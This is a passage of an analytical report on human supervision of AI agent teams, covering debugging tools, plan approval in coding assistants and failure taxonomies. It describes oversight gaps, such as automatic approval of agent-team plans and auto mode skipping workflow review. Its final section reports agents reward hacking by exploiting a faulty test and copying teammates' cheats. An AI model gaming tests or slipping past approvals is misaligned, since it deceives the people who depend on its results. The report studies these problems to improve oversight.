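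The aquarium's ticket prices also varied from day to day. Three participants noticed, and one wanted the calculation based on the average price, another on the highest, and the third on weekends only. All three are sensible readings of the original question, but a benchmark with a single correct answer would mark at least two of them wrong.

This complicates the count of errors, but it is also a reason for human review that will remain as models improve. A stronger model may stop guessing ticket prices, but it still can't know whether the family goes on weekends unless somebody tells it. The family may not think to mention this until they see that the price depends on the day. The later two studies couldn't examine this because their questions had fixed answers and participants only imagined having asked them.

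A plan that users approve at the start can't include preferences they form later. Participants wanted the agents to ask more questions when a request was vague, preferably several at once to avoid repeated interruptions. Four participants also wanted to go back to a completed step, change it and rerun the task from there, as developers can with AGDebugger, a tool for correcting teams of agents.

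## AGDebugger, OrchVis and Pista: changing course after the run has begun

A plan chosen in advance can't reflect what the agents find while carrying it out. Suppose the searcher in the library example discovers that one of the comparison towns gave up Sunday opening last year. The council member would probably want to know why before reading a recommendation, but the plan is unlikely to include a step for finding out. With AgentCoord, whose strategy stays fixed during a run, the member would have to add the step and run the agents again. Several other systems let people intervene during the run.

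### Rewinding a conversation between agents

For *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) began by interviewing five Microsoft developers who had built such systems. The developers described a common failure in which the agents would propose a reasonable plan and carry out the first few steps correctly, then get stuck on one step, which disrupted everything after it.

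The developers wanted to return to the last point where the work was on track and try again from there. Instead, they had to restart the whole run after every change and wait for the agents to reach the point where the error had occurred. The error didn't always recur, because a language model can respond differently each time. To find the error, they had to read a text file of 50 to 100 messages or more.

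The researchers built AGDebugger to meet these needs. The agents work by sending each other messages, and AGDebugger saves every agent's state before each message is processed. A user can pause the run, send an agent a new message, or let the messages through one at a time. To rewind, the user picks an earlier message and either edits it or leaves it unchanged to see whether a second attempt goes better. AGDebugger then restores the saved state, and the agents continue from there. An overview shows each attempt as a column of colored blocks, so the user can see where a new attempt split off.

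AGDebugger's branches are alternative runs that share real results, whereas AgentCoord's are alternative plans that have not been run. If the analyst in the library example misused two correct figures, the user could edit the message with the analyst's instructions and keep both figures. The user would then see what the change led to instead of predicting it from a plan.

Rewinding is only approximate. For the agent that browses the web, AGDebugger saves the page's address and the position on it, but not what the website has recorded in the meantime. Rewinding also can't unsend an email. Epperson and colleagues recommend safeguards before irreversible actions, which is the purpose of Magentic-UI's action approvals.

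### What 14 people did with it

The researchers tested AGDebugger with two questions that a team of five agents consistently got wrong. One was how many at bats the New York Yankees player with the most walks in the 1977 regular season had that season. The agents exchanged 71 messages before giving a wrong answer.

Six people first looked for the errors in two runs, each spending 15 minutes on one run with AGDebugger and 15 on the other with a version that couldn't rewind. They read for about 10 of those minutes before trying an edit. Five of the six preferred AGDebugger, but the participants described the errors equally well with both versions. Rewinding therefore seems more useful for testing an explanation than for finding one.

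Eight other people then received a list of the known errors and had 30 minutes to steer one of the runs to the right answer. They edited messages 24 times.

| Kind of edit | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Make an instruction more specific | 14 | Sort the table by walks and use the first row |
| Simplify an instruction | 5 | Identify the player, and leave the at bats for later |
| Change the plan | 5 | Look for a Python library with baseball statistics |

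Two of the eight people got the right answer. One had told the agents to use code instead of searching the web, and the other had told them to sort a table first. Epperson and colleagues count the second edit as a simplification, but they use a very similar instruction as their example of a more specific one. The counts therefore don't show which kind of edit works best.

Two out of eight is a poor result, given that participants had a list of the errors and a question with a known answer. They rated the ability to rewind and edit at 4.9 out of 5 anyway, mainly because it helped them understand how the agents behaved. That understanding is very useful to a developer who will run the same agents again, but much less useful to a council member who needs one page.

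### Edits that seemed to do nothing

Some edits failed because participants didn't know how the agents worked. The web-browsing agent could carry out only one action per instruction, such as opening a page or clicking a button, so it failed when some participants told it to visit three websites and then report back. No participants changed the agents' underlying settings, apparently for fear of breaking something.

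The position of an edit also seemed to matter, since both successful participants had edited messages near the start of the conversation. Late in a conversation, an agent has a long history to draw on, and the older messages may outweigh a new one. One participant wrote "I JUST NEED THE LIST OF CITIES" after several attempts.

When a result improved after an edit, participants couldn't be sure the edit was the cause, because the model might have done better the second time anyway. Repeating the same edit several times would help settle this, and Epperson and colleagues suggest that future tools support it.

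Users who change their mind during a run have similar trouble. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested web agents running on six models by adding to, revising or withdrawing part of the request partway through. The updates generally improved success, but unevenly, and even capable agents often kept acting on assumptions the user had just changed. Users therefore still have to check whether the agent has followed a correction.

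### OrchVis: showing the details only when goals conflict

AGDebugger's users had to read a lot before they could do anything. *OrchVis* (Zhou, 2025) proposes a design that hides most of the work until the user needs to make a decision. It separates goals from tasks. A goal is an outcome the user wants, such as a confirmed ticket from Atlanta to San Francisco for under $400. Tasks are the actions that might achieve it, such as searching for flights, applying a coupon and checking out.

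The user describes a trip, and OrchVis proposes goals for the flight, the hotel and the itinerary. The user can edit these goals before anything runs. An orchestrator then assigns the tasks to agents, and the user sees the assignments only if they ask.

During the run, a verifier checks the results against conditions attached to each goal. If the outbound flight would arrive too late for a show that evening, for example, OrchVis marks the two goals as conflicting, opens a panel showing the tasks behind them, and suggests repairs with their predicted effects on progress, risk and cost. Only the affected branches pause, so an agent booking the hotel could continue while the user decides about the flight.

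The verifier also gives each goal a score. Hard conditions are requirements and soft conditions are preferences:

*S* = (hard conditions met / all hard conditions) + λ × (soft conditions met / all soft conditions)

The weight λ sets how much the preferences count, and Zhou doesn't give a value for it. Suppose a goal has four hard conditions and two soft ones, and λ is 0.5. A result that meets three hard conditions and both soft ones scores

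*S* = 3/4 + 0.5 × 2/2 = 1.25

A result that meets all four requirements but neither preference scores 1.00, which is lower than the score when the traveler misses the show but gets a nonstop flight and a window seat. With four hard conditions, λ would have to be below 0.25 to prevent this. OrchVis separately reports whether the goal has been achieved, so the failure would still be visible, but the score alone isn't a reliable way to rank alternatives.

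Hiding the tasks also makes users rely heavily on the verifier. In Magentic-UI's aquarium task, for example, an answer based on a guessed ticket price would meet a goal that asked only for a dollar figure, so OrchVis would not open the panel.

Zhou leaves a user study of OrchVis to future work, so it isn't known whether people notice the right conflicts or open the details when they should. *CohortFlow* (2026) takes the emphasis on goals further with an agent that selects groups of patients from clinical data. Users correct the definition of the group they want, and the agent follows the revised definition in its later work.

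### Pista: approving a spreadsheet one step at a time

Spreadsheet users may be accountable for every cell an agent fills in. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with Pista, a Microsoft Excel add-in whose single agent pauses for the user at each important step.

Pista first shows an overview of its intended actions and an editable list of decisions, such as how to treat missing values. During the run, it pauses after changing data or formulas, or making a choice that affects later steps. The user sees the formula, the cells it reads and the cells it fills, with an explanation. If one formula fills 500 cells, reading the formula is much quicker than checking 500 numbers.

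The user can ask about the step or request a change to it alone. When later steps depend on the changed one, Pista creates a branch and redoes them there. It keeps the original version, and the user can switch between the two and compare results. An earlier prototype had no branches, and five of the eight people who tried it hesitated to edit because they couldn't tell what else would change.

Sabouri and colleagues then recruited 12 graduate students and four financial analysts. Each participant did two financial tasks with five requirements each, one with Pista and one with the same agent without Pista's features. This second version made its changes directly and summarized them afterward.

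| Average | Pista | Plain agent |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requirements met | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Issues detected per session | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Words per written request | 12.9 | 27.6 |
| Relevant points in participants' explanations of the agent's work | 4.38 | 2.94 |

The paper reports only the last two differences as statistically significant. Participants also sent fewer requests with Pista than with the plain agent, which averaged 4.00. The paper gives Pista's average as 3.18 in one place and 2.19 in another. Fifteen of the 16 participants used branching. Participants felt more in control with Pista, and 12 felt more ownership of the result.

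The spreadsheets were about equally good. Pista had flagged some of the issues that were counted as detected. Participants' fuller explanations are more interesting, because someone who understands a spreadsheet can better defend or repair it later. But participants had just read Pista's explanation of each step, so they may partly have been repeating it.

Sabouri and colleagues' results give little support for their argument that taking part in the work leads to calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable the agent is. Participants said they trusted Pista more, yet nearly half the requirements went unmet with either agent. One participant trusted Pista enough that they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" in checking. If people approve each step and then check the overall result less carefully, step-by-step control could leave them more confident in a result that is no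 better.

### How often to ask for confirmation

Checking agents' work at every step takes time, but checking only at the end can mean redoing everything. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) looked for the schedule of checks that takes the least time. They first watched eight people supervise agents on five tasks each. Seven disliked checking only at the end, but one participant said "I'd rather do it myself" about checking every step.

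When a result looked wrong, people usually went back to the start and inspected the steps in order until they found the first error. They told the agent how to fix it, then waited while the agent redid the rest. The model adds up the expected time for this routine. Let *i* be the last step the user has confirmed and *j* the step after which the software next asks for confirmation. The expected time to finish is

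*T*(*i*, *j*) = *c* + *P*(no error) × *V*(*j*) + Σ *P*(first error at step *m*) × [*D* + *F* + *R* + *V*(*m* − 1)]

The sum runs over every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*. Here *c* is the time to confirm, *D* the time to inspect the steps up to the error, *F* the time to explain the correction, and *R* the time to redo the work from the error onward. *V* is the expected time from a given point under the best schedule. The software works backward from the end of the task to find the best next check from each point.

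For example, suppose two steps remain and the agent has an 85 percent chance of getting each one right. Confirming takes one minute, inspecting a step takes one minute, and redoing a step takes ten. The example leaves out the time to explain a correction, because it doesn't affect which schedule is best.

Let *A* be the expected time when only one step remains. The user confirms once, and in 15 percent of cases also spends 11 minutes on inspecting and redoing the step, which then needs another check:

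*A* = 1 + 0.15 × (11 + *A*), so *A* ≈ 3.12 minutes

If the user checks only after both steps, an error in the first one costs 21 minutes, because the agent must redo both. An error in the second one alone has a probability of 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275 and costs 12 minutes, after which one step still needs confirming. The expected time *B* is

*B* = 1 + 0.15 × (21 + *B*) + 0.1275 × (12 + *A*), so *B* ≈ 7.15 minutes

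If the user checks after each step, it is

*C* = 1 + 0.85 × *A* + 0.15 × (11 + *C*), so *C* ≈ 6.24 minutes

The extra check saves almost a minute. If redoing a step took one minute instead of ten, the same check would waste about 40 seconds.

The number of confirmation requests also depends on the agent's accuracy. In a simulated 16-step task, the model placed a confirmation request after nearly every step when the agent got at most 70 percent of steps right. At 99 percent, it placed only one, at the end.

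Zhou and colleagues then tested the schedule on 48 people from a university community. A simulated agent filled a shopping cart, edited images and played the cooking game *Overcooked*, with errors planted at set points. People took an average of 229 seconds with the model's schedule, 13.5 percent less than the 265 seconds they took when they checked only at the end. Thirty-nine of the 48 preferred the model's schedule.

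Intermediate checks cut the time by about 29 percent when the error came early and about 2 percent when it came in the middle, but made the run 4.5 percent slower when it came late. The main comparison seems to cover only runs with an error. At the accuracy rates the researchers assumed, roughly one run in three would have no error, and the extra checks would only add time to those runs.

A more serious limitation is that the model assumes people always recognize an error when they check. In the preliminary sessions, people failed to identify an error in five of 40 attempts, and the Magentic-UI studies found far more misses. If someone confirms a wrong step, the software treats everything up to that point as correct, so a later search for the error would start in the wrong place. Zhou and colleagues measured how long people took but don't report how many errors those people missed.

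People's sense of when to check wasn't a good substitute for the model. They wanted frequent checks on a complex task such as planning a trip and few on a simple one such as buying groceries, but agents often failed at the shopping task too.

### A model as the supervisor

*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compares supervision before, during and after a run, using the same questions for each. The supervisor was a language model, so the results don't show how well people would supervise at any of these stages.

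The supervisor, Qwen3-8B, oversaw a weaker agent that answered questions by searching Wikipedia. For planning, it wrote one plan that the agent could consult throughout the run. For steering, it read the agent's history during the run and sent about one short note per question. For verification, it accepted the finished answer or sent it back with comments, up to three times. The researchers tested each method before and after training the supervisor with reinforcement learning, which rewarded it when the agent's answers improved.

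Without supervision, the agent scored an average of 42.70 out of 100 on seven sets of questions, measured by how closely its words matched the reference answers. The supervisor changed that score as follows:

| Supervision | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Planning beforehand | +1.04 | +3.21 |
| Steering during the run | +1.84 | +6.66 |
| Verifying afterward | −1.13 | +2.17 |

Steering's lead before training is doubtful, because planning gained more (2.34 points versus 1.60) when another language model judged whether the answers were correct. After training, steering was well ahead on both measures.

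Steering suits errors that develop gradually. In one example, the agent identified the actress it needed in its first search, but then ran three more searches on the same film. Each search looked reasonable by itself. A plan can list the next step but can't show, during the run, that the agent already has enough information to move on.

The researchers also tested steering, but not the other two methods, on a team with a planner, two searchers, a verifier and a summarizer. The supervisor reviewed what one agent was about to pass to the next, and could let it through, attach a note or send it back. An untrained supervisor that intervened moderately lowered the score by 1.04 points. When it had to intervene at every handoff, the score fell by 7.14 points and the agents took 24.1 turns per question instead of 9.2. A trained supervisor working at every handoff raised the score by 5.34 points.

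So more chances to intervene did harm until the supervisor had learned to use them. It learned over thousands of questions by comparing what happened from the same point with and without its notes. People who steer their own agents almost never see that comparison. AGDebugger could provide it if users ran the agents several times from the same saved point, with and without the edit.

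## Plan approval in coding and research assistants in use today

Before changing any code, several coding assistants now ask people to approve a plan. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both have a "plan mode" for this. GitHub added one to the command-line version of Copilot in January 2026, describing it as one of users' most requested features (GitHub, 2026). In this mode, Copilot asks about the scope of the request, then writes a structured plan before any code.

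xAI's *Plan Mode* describes a similar arrangement for that company's coding agent. xAI recommends planning for unclear requirements and high-impact changes, and skipping it for renames and obvious bug fixes. This is sensible advice, given that people in the Plan-Then-Execute experiment tended to spoil plans that were already sound.

### One approval in Claude Code

Suppose a developer wants the town library's website to show Sunday opening hours. The developer presses Shift+Tab until Claude Code is in plan mode, then types the request. Claude, the underlying model, reads the project's files, runs commands to explore them and may ask questions. According to Anthropic, Claude Code blocks edits until the user approves a plan, except in terminal sessions where the user has made it possible to bypass permission checks.

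Claude then proposes to add Sunday to the table of opening hours, show it on the home page and update the tests. The developer knows that the room-booking page rejects Sunday dates, which the plan overlooks. Claude Code offers three responses:

- approve the plan and let Claude work in auto mode, in which a second model reviews risky actions in the user's place
- approve the plan but review each edit
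- keep planning, and tell Claude what to change

The developer can also press Ctrl+G to open the plan in a text editor and add a line about the booking page. Editing the plan this way is the simplest form of direct manipulation. A written request is global feedback, because Claude could change any part of the plan in response.

Once the developer approves the plan, Claude starts editing. Developers can approve it by accident, because Shift+Tab normally leaves plan mode but approves the plan if the approval prompt is open.

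*What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?* (2025) describes a developer's inspection of the feature in December 2025. The plan was an ordinary text file. Claude's instructions were to include only its recommended approach and to keep the plan short enough to scan quickly but detailed enough to carry out. The developer found that only the instructions and repeated reminders kept Claude from editing the code during planning, so the blocking that Anthropic now describes seems stricter.

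In its training material, Anthropic recommends that the engineer ask what the change could break, which step is riskiest and which options Claude rejected, and keep revising the plan until someone who hasn't seen the conversation could implement it. These are good questions, but a plan that meets this standard will often be too long to scan quickly.

### How much an approval binds the run

After approval, Claude reads the plan file and works from it, but none of the checks that Anthropic describes compares Claude's actions with the plan. In auto mode, Claude Code allows most edits to the project's own files without review. The second model mainly reviews shell commands and network operations, looking for actions that are dangerous or go beyond the user's request. If Claude rewrote the opening hours for the whole week instead of adding Sunday, the developer might not find out until the work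 was finished.

A developer who had chosen to review each edit could stop that change. In that case, the plan is binding only because the developer checks the edits against it.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that coding agents often depart from their text plans. Some departures are improvements, but the developer who approved the plan does not decide which steps the agent drops.

Claude Code also treats limits stated in conversation differently from those set in its configuration. If a user types "wait until I review before deploying," the reviewing model blocks deployments until the user lifts the restriction. Claude can't lift it by deciding that the review has happened. But the reviewing model finds the restriction by rereading the conversation, and Claude Code may lose that message when it condenses a long conversation to save space. For a guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule,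 a setting that the software enforces in every mode.

Codex also has hard limits that don't depend on the plan. OpenAI's *Codex* describes a sandbox, enforced by the operating system, that typically confines the agent to the current project. A separate policy determines when the agent must ask before acting. These measures can keep an agent from damaging files elsewhere on the computer, but they don't ensure that it builds the design the user approved.

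### Plans that run as code

In Claude Code's dynamic workflows, Claude writes the plan as a program that starts the agents and passes results between them. Claude Code then runs the program. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* contrasts this with ordinary delegation, in which Claude decides turn by turn which agent to start next.

Anthropic argues in *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* that coordinating the agents outside the conversation keeps the plan on track however large the task becomes. In *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, Tuggle and Chan (2026) give the example of fact-checking an investor update, where one aim is to make sure the verification runs. A model directing the work itself might skip the last few claims, whereas a loop in a program covers every claim on the list.

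One of Anthropic's sample programs looks for missing login checks on a website. An agent lists the relevant files, and the program starts a separate agent to inspect each one. The program can't ensure that the list is complete or that the agents read carefully. Its last line discards empty results, including those left by agents that failed, so the files assigned to those agents would be missing from the results. A user who read the program before approving it could notice this, but a summary such as "inspect each file" wouldn't reveal it.

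Claude Code's approval prompt shows the planned phases and lets the user open the program, edit it or cancel. But the user has to know some JavaScript to understand the program, much as users had to know some Python to understand AutoGen's code in 2023.

People can also use workflows for research. Claude Code's built-in `/deep-research` command searches the web from several angles, cross-checks the sources, has agents vote on each claim and leaves rejected claims out of the report. A council member could use it to ask about Sunday opening, but the phases would probably look much the same for any question, so approving them wouldn't settle whether university libraries count.

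Users can pause or stop a workflow but can't give it new instructions while it runs. If a person needs to approve each stage, Anthropic suggests making each one a separate workflow. Jarred Sumner used several workflows to translate Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, from one programming language to another. In the main one, hundreds of agents wrote the new code, with two reviewers for each file. The translation came to about 750,000 lines and took eleven days, and 99.8 percent of the existing tests passed. At that scale, a person can check that the program assigns two reviewers to every file but can't read most of what the reviewers write.

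Users can stop a run, edit the program and relaunch it. Claude Code reuses saved results up to the first agent whose instructions have changed, then reruns that agent and every agent that started after it. In the library plan, if Visits started before Costs, changing the instructions for Visits would also repeat the search for costs. AIPOM, by contrast, reruns only the steps that depend on the change.

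### When Claude Code skips the approval

Claude Code enforces these programs more strictly than its text plans, yet many users will rarely see one before it runs. In auto mode, Claude Code prompts for approval only the first time a user launches a workflow. That approval covers all later launches, even though Claude may write a different program for each. If the user has turned on `ultracode`, which makes Claude plan a workflow for every substantial task, auto mode skips the first prompt too. In manual mode, Claude Code prompts for approval before every run unless the user has opted out for a particular saved workflow.

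When Anthropic introduced auto mode, developers had to switch it on themselves, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. In current versions, terminal sessions normally start in auto mode, and Anthropic recommends it for workflows. A user who never changes the settings will therefore approve one workflow and can then run any number of others without seeing their plans in advance.

Claude Code also has an experimental feature called agent teams, which is off by default. A lead agent gives work to other Claude sessions, called teammates, which can message each other. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, a teammate that starts while the lead is in plan mode has to write a plan and request the lead's approval before it edits anything. Claude Code immediately grants the request without the lead or the user reviewing the plan.

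Osmani's *Claude Code Swarms* describes an earlier arrangement where the teammate waited for the lead to approve its approach. Anthropic calls the current automatic approval a deliberate exception to the usual permission requests, but doesn't give a reason for it. Writing a plan may still improve the teammate's work, but the approval no longer provides any oversight.

During the run, users can open any teammate's record, send it a message or stop it. Each teammate's edits and commands still go through the usual permission checks. But users don't approve the division of labor in advance, and once the feature is on, Claude can form a team without being asked.

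### The products compared

The answers for Codex describe the product as of May 2026.

| | Claude Code plan mode | Claude Code agent teams | Claude Code workflows | Codex plan mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the plan | Text | Task list, plus text plans from teammates | List of phases, with a program behind it | Text |
| Alternatives offered | One recommended approach | No | No, though agents can compare drafts | No, but users can copy the conversation and try again |
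| Revising one part alone | By hand | By messaging a teammate | By hand, in the program | By asking in the conversation |
| Agents and assignments visible | Not normally part of the plan | During the run | In the program beforehand, and during the run | During the run |
| After approval | Given to the model as text | Given to the model as text | Run by software | Given to the model as text |

None of these products draws the plan as a graph or puts several plans side by side, as AgentCoord does with its branches. Codex comes closest to branching. OpenAI's *Slash commands in Codex CLI* describes a `/fork` command that copies the conversation into a new thread, so the user can try another approach and keep the original. A user who wanted three plans could make two copies and request a different plan in each, but would have to switch between threads to compare them. *Plan mode*, a change to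 Codex's code from early 2026, displays a single proposed plan as a highlighted block of text with the prompt "Implement this plan?"

A Claude Code workflow can draft a plan from several angles and have agents compare the drafts. This may work well when one plan is more likely to produce correct code, but it works less well when the choice depends on taste or local knowledge, because the person with that knowledge may see only the plan the agents chose.

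The products also show users little about cost before they approve a plan. FlowForge at least counts the planned model calls. Anthropic suggests running a workflow on a small part of the task first to gauge the expense. By default, Claude is instructed to aim for fewer than 10 agents per workflow, or fewer than five on the cheaper Pro plan. Claude can exceed this guideline, but the software limits each run to 1,000 agents.

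### Why the makers chose text

Anthropic briefly offered something closer to AMBIPOM's targeted feedback. Its *Week 15 · April 6–10, 2026* (2026) introduced Ultraplan, which drafted a plan online and let users comment on individual sections. According to *Claude Code's Ultraplan Bridges the Gap Between Planning and Execution*, users could highlight a passage to comment on it and mark sections with emoji to approve them or request changes.

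Anthropic has since removed Ultraplan. Anthropic's *Ultraplan is no longer available* says only that experimental features may change or disappear based on feedback, and directs people to plan mode or cloud sessions. The removal is therefore weak evidence about whether people found it useful to comment on sections of a plan.

OpenAI's advice, by contrast, suggests that planning is the main occasion for users to say what they want. Its *Best practices* guide recommends planning when a task is complex, ambiguous or hard to describe, because Codex can gather information and ask questions before it writes code. The guide lists watching Codex step by step as a common mistake, and encourages people to do their own work while it runs. In the Codex app, OpenAI suggests using plan mode to define a goal, which Codex then pursues until it finishes, pauses or needs more input. Users can still send corrections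 while Codex works.

This makes sense for someone who knows the requirements in advance. It would have helped less with the aquarium tickets in the Magentic-UI study, where some people realized what they wanted only after the agents had found the prices.

The developer who inspected Claude Code's plan mode doubted that planning needs a special interface. They felt more in control when they asked the model to write a plan into a visible file, which they could read and edit before anything happened. People can open text files in any editor and already know how to change them. A plan for one coding agent also has fewer handoffs than a plan for a team, so a graph would have less to show. For a workflow with many agents, a graph of the program could help people who can't read JavaScript, but Claude Code offers them only the list of phases.

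### What approval counts can't show

A company can count how often users approve a plan, edit it or interrupt the run, but these counts are hard to interpret. A user may approve a plan unchanged after studying it for ten minutes, after glancing at it, or by accidentally pressing Shift+Tab. If the counts included agent teams, some approvals would involve no person.

Changes over time, such as the decline in checking among AMBIPOM's users, are just as ambiguous. A user who switches from manual to auto mode will answer fewer requests, but they may have learned which actions are safe or may be tired of being asked. A change in the default can also reduce the number of requests without any change in what users think. Interruptions are also hard to interpret, since a user who interrupts often may be supervising closely or may have approved a bad plan, while one who never interrupts may have a reliable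 agent or may not be watching.

More detailed records would help somewhat. For workflows, a company could record whether the user opened the program and how long it stayed open, then compare that with how often the user later undid the agents' work. But a program can stay open without the user reading it. Testing whether users read carefully would require showing them a mix of sound plans and plans with known faults.

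## The MAST failure study: which faults of agent teams a plan can show

A reviewer can find only the faults that are already in a plan, so the value of plan review depends on why teams of agents fail. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a widely used classification of these failures, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST).

### How Cemri and colleagues labeled the failures

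The researchers collected 1,642 runs of seven multi-agent systems, including AG2 and ChatDev. In ChatDev, agents play the staff of a software company. Most of the tasks involved programming, math or general questions, and the agents ran on GPT-4o and other models of its generation.

Experts first read a smaller set of runs and noted what went wrong, without a fixed list of categories. Three people then labeled the same runs separately, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions over several rounds, which left 14 kinds of failure. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

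κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of labels on which two people agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. For example, if they agree on 94 percent of labels and would agree on 74 percent by chance, κ is 0.20 / 0.26, or about 0.77. The three people reached a κ of 0.88. A language model then labeled the whole collection, and its κ with the human labels was 0.77.

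Both scores are high, but the published set of human-labeled runs has only 19 runs. *MAESTRO* (2026) also found that different language models disagreed about the detailed causes of the same failures. Those models saw only the final answers, which reveal less than a full run.

MAST has three groups of failures: system design issues (44.2 percent of the labels), misalignment between agents (32.3 percent) and task verification (23.5 percent). Plan review is unlikely to catch the most common system design failure, repeating a finished step, because a plan normally lists each step once.

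### Sorting the failures by when a person could see them

The table sorts MAST's 14 failures by whether someone reading a detailed plan could have seen the problem. The sorting is a judgment based on MAST's definitions, not part of MAST itself, and some placements are debatable.

| Failure | Share of labels | Reason for the placement |
|---|---|---|
| **Visible in the plan** | **9.7%** | |
| No or incomplete verification | 8.2% | The plan has no checking step, or the step covers only part of the result |
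| Disobeying a role | 1.5% | Vague or overlapping roles appear in the agents' descriptions |
| **Partly visible** | **48.3%** | |
| Not knowing when to stop | 12.4% | A reader can spot a missing stopping rule, but an agent may overlook a clear one |
| Disobeying the task | 11.8% | The plan may omit a requirement, or an agent may ignore one that is there |
| Incorrect verification | 9.1% | The plan can specify what to check against, but not how well the agent will check |
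| Drifting from the task | 7.4% | The team may receive the wrong instructions, or wander from the right ones |
| Not asking for clarification | 6.8% | Some ambiguities are in the request, and others appear only in what the agents find |
| Withholding information | 0.8% | A missing arrow is visible, but an incomplete message isn't |
| **Visible only in the run** | **42.0%** | |
| Repeating a finished step | 15.7% | The plan lists the step once |
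| Acting against its own reasoning | 13.2% | The agent hasn't reasoned or acted yet |
| Stopping early | 6.2% | The plan continues past the point where the agents will stop |
| Losing the conversation history | 2.8% | This depends on how the software handles a long run |
| Restarting the conversation | 2.2% | The conversation hasn't begun |
| Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% | An arrow shows that the input arrives, not that the agent uses it |

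Plan review would prevent at most about 58 percent of these failures, even if a reader caught everything in the first two classes. The true share must be much lower, because many of the partly visible failures start during the run. If half of them did, the maximum would be about 34 percent. Counting the whole first class also overstates what review can prevent, since an agent can disobey a clear role. People also miss some visible faults, as happened in the AIPOM pilot.

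The percentages are shares of failure labels, and one run can have several labels. Some runs succeeded despite a labeled failure. Preventing a third of the failures therefore wouldn't necessarily make a third of the failed runs succeed.

Cemri and colleagues' attempts to repair ChatDev suggest how much a better design can help. On a small set of programming tasks, clearer roles raised the success rate from 25.0 to 34.4 percent. Changing the team's structure so that work continued until a reviewing agent approved it raised the rate to 40.6 percent. A person could make either change in a plan, but most tasks still failed with either one.

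### Where the faults began

A MAST label describes a symptom, and the fault behind it may have occurred much earlier. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced 95 failed runs back to the first error that led to the failure. In 13 runs, the error was already present when the team received its task. In another 24, it occurred while an agent was planning or choosing its next action. These 37 runs are 39 percent of the total, though some of the 24 errors were in decisions that agents made partway through a run, which no one could have reviewed beforehand.

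Failures with the same label often had different origins. Of the 15 runs in which agents drifted from the task, 10 had gone wrong at the start, usually because a manager agent gave the team a garbled question or a different one. A person who saw those instructions before the run could have noticed the mistake, so drifting is marked "partly visible" in the table. Wang and colleagues also compared their results with human labels of the decisive mistake in 88 runs. In 37 of these runs, they found an earlier origin, usually a wrong assumption already in the plan or the agents' list of facts.

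The researchers judged that human review could have addressed the error in 33 percent of the runs, and that a contract fixing the goal, limits and acceptance criteria in advance could have addressed it in 67 percent. Nobody reran the agents with these controls in place to test this. Claude did the labeling, and the researchers haven't yet checked how well its labels agree with people's.

### Failures of stronger models

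MAST's figures come from models that are now old. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that the systems were research frameworks, not products in daily use. Recent studies with stronger models suggest that verification has become a larger part of the problem.

*CLI-Universe* (2026) sorted the failures of four models on command-line tasks into categories similar to MAST's. Verification problems accounted for 47 to 60 percent of failures, compared with 23.5 percent in MAST, though the figures aren't directly comparable because *CLI-Universe* gave each failed run only one label. Claude Opus 4.6 often checked its work, but too superficially to find the error, so a plan that included a checking step would not have revealed the problem.

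In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) applied MAST to 310 runs of an agent that diagnosed computer outages. Failed runs had an average of 2.6 kinds of failure with Gemini-3-Flash and 5.3 with the weaker GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-OSS-120B lost its conversation history in 24 percent of runs, and Gemini-3-Flash in none. Incorrect verification was the strongest predictor of failure across the models tested.

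Both studies used single agents, so they can't update the figures for misalignment between agents. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) examined 3,211 failed runs by agent teams and found that failures to correct mistakes and reach sound agreement were more common than isolated first mistakes. A plan could include a round of discussion, but a reader couldn't tell from the plan whether the discussion would correct any mistakes.

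*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) examined 6,028 runs by three leading models on hard tasks. The most common failures were wrong facts, programming errors and changes that broke hidden tests. None of these would normally appear in a plan. On the AMBIPOM benchmark, stronger planners also produced plans with fewer faults. The share of failures that plan review could catch has therefore probably fallen since Cemri and colleagues collected their runs.

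### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also learn bad behavior from each other during a run. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

Each agent received a programming problem with one test that only a wrong answer would pass. The instructions were to not tailor code to the tests, and to stop and explain if the task couldn't be completed. An agent could cheat, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer for that test's input. When agents running on gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7 percent cheated.

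Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 that worked in rounds. Teammates shared a file containing each agent's code from the previous round, and the software marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

Agents that saw cheats might have been working on problems that were easier to cheat on, so Vaid also planted cheats in the shared file. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 percent for gpt-5.6-luna and from 9 to 86 percent for gpt-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

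A sound plan wouldn't reveal this problem. It would have the agents write code, test it, share the results and continue, and all of them would have instructions not to cheat. A reader couldn't tell that one test was wrong or that the agents would copy a teammate who exploited it.

However, several choices that a plan could show did affect how much agents cheated:

- **What counts as accepted.** Vaid told 68 agents working alone that code passing the visible tests is accepted, and 30 of them cheated. Among 68 agents in teams that had an empty file and no such statement, 4 did. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests.
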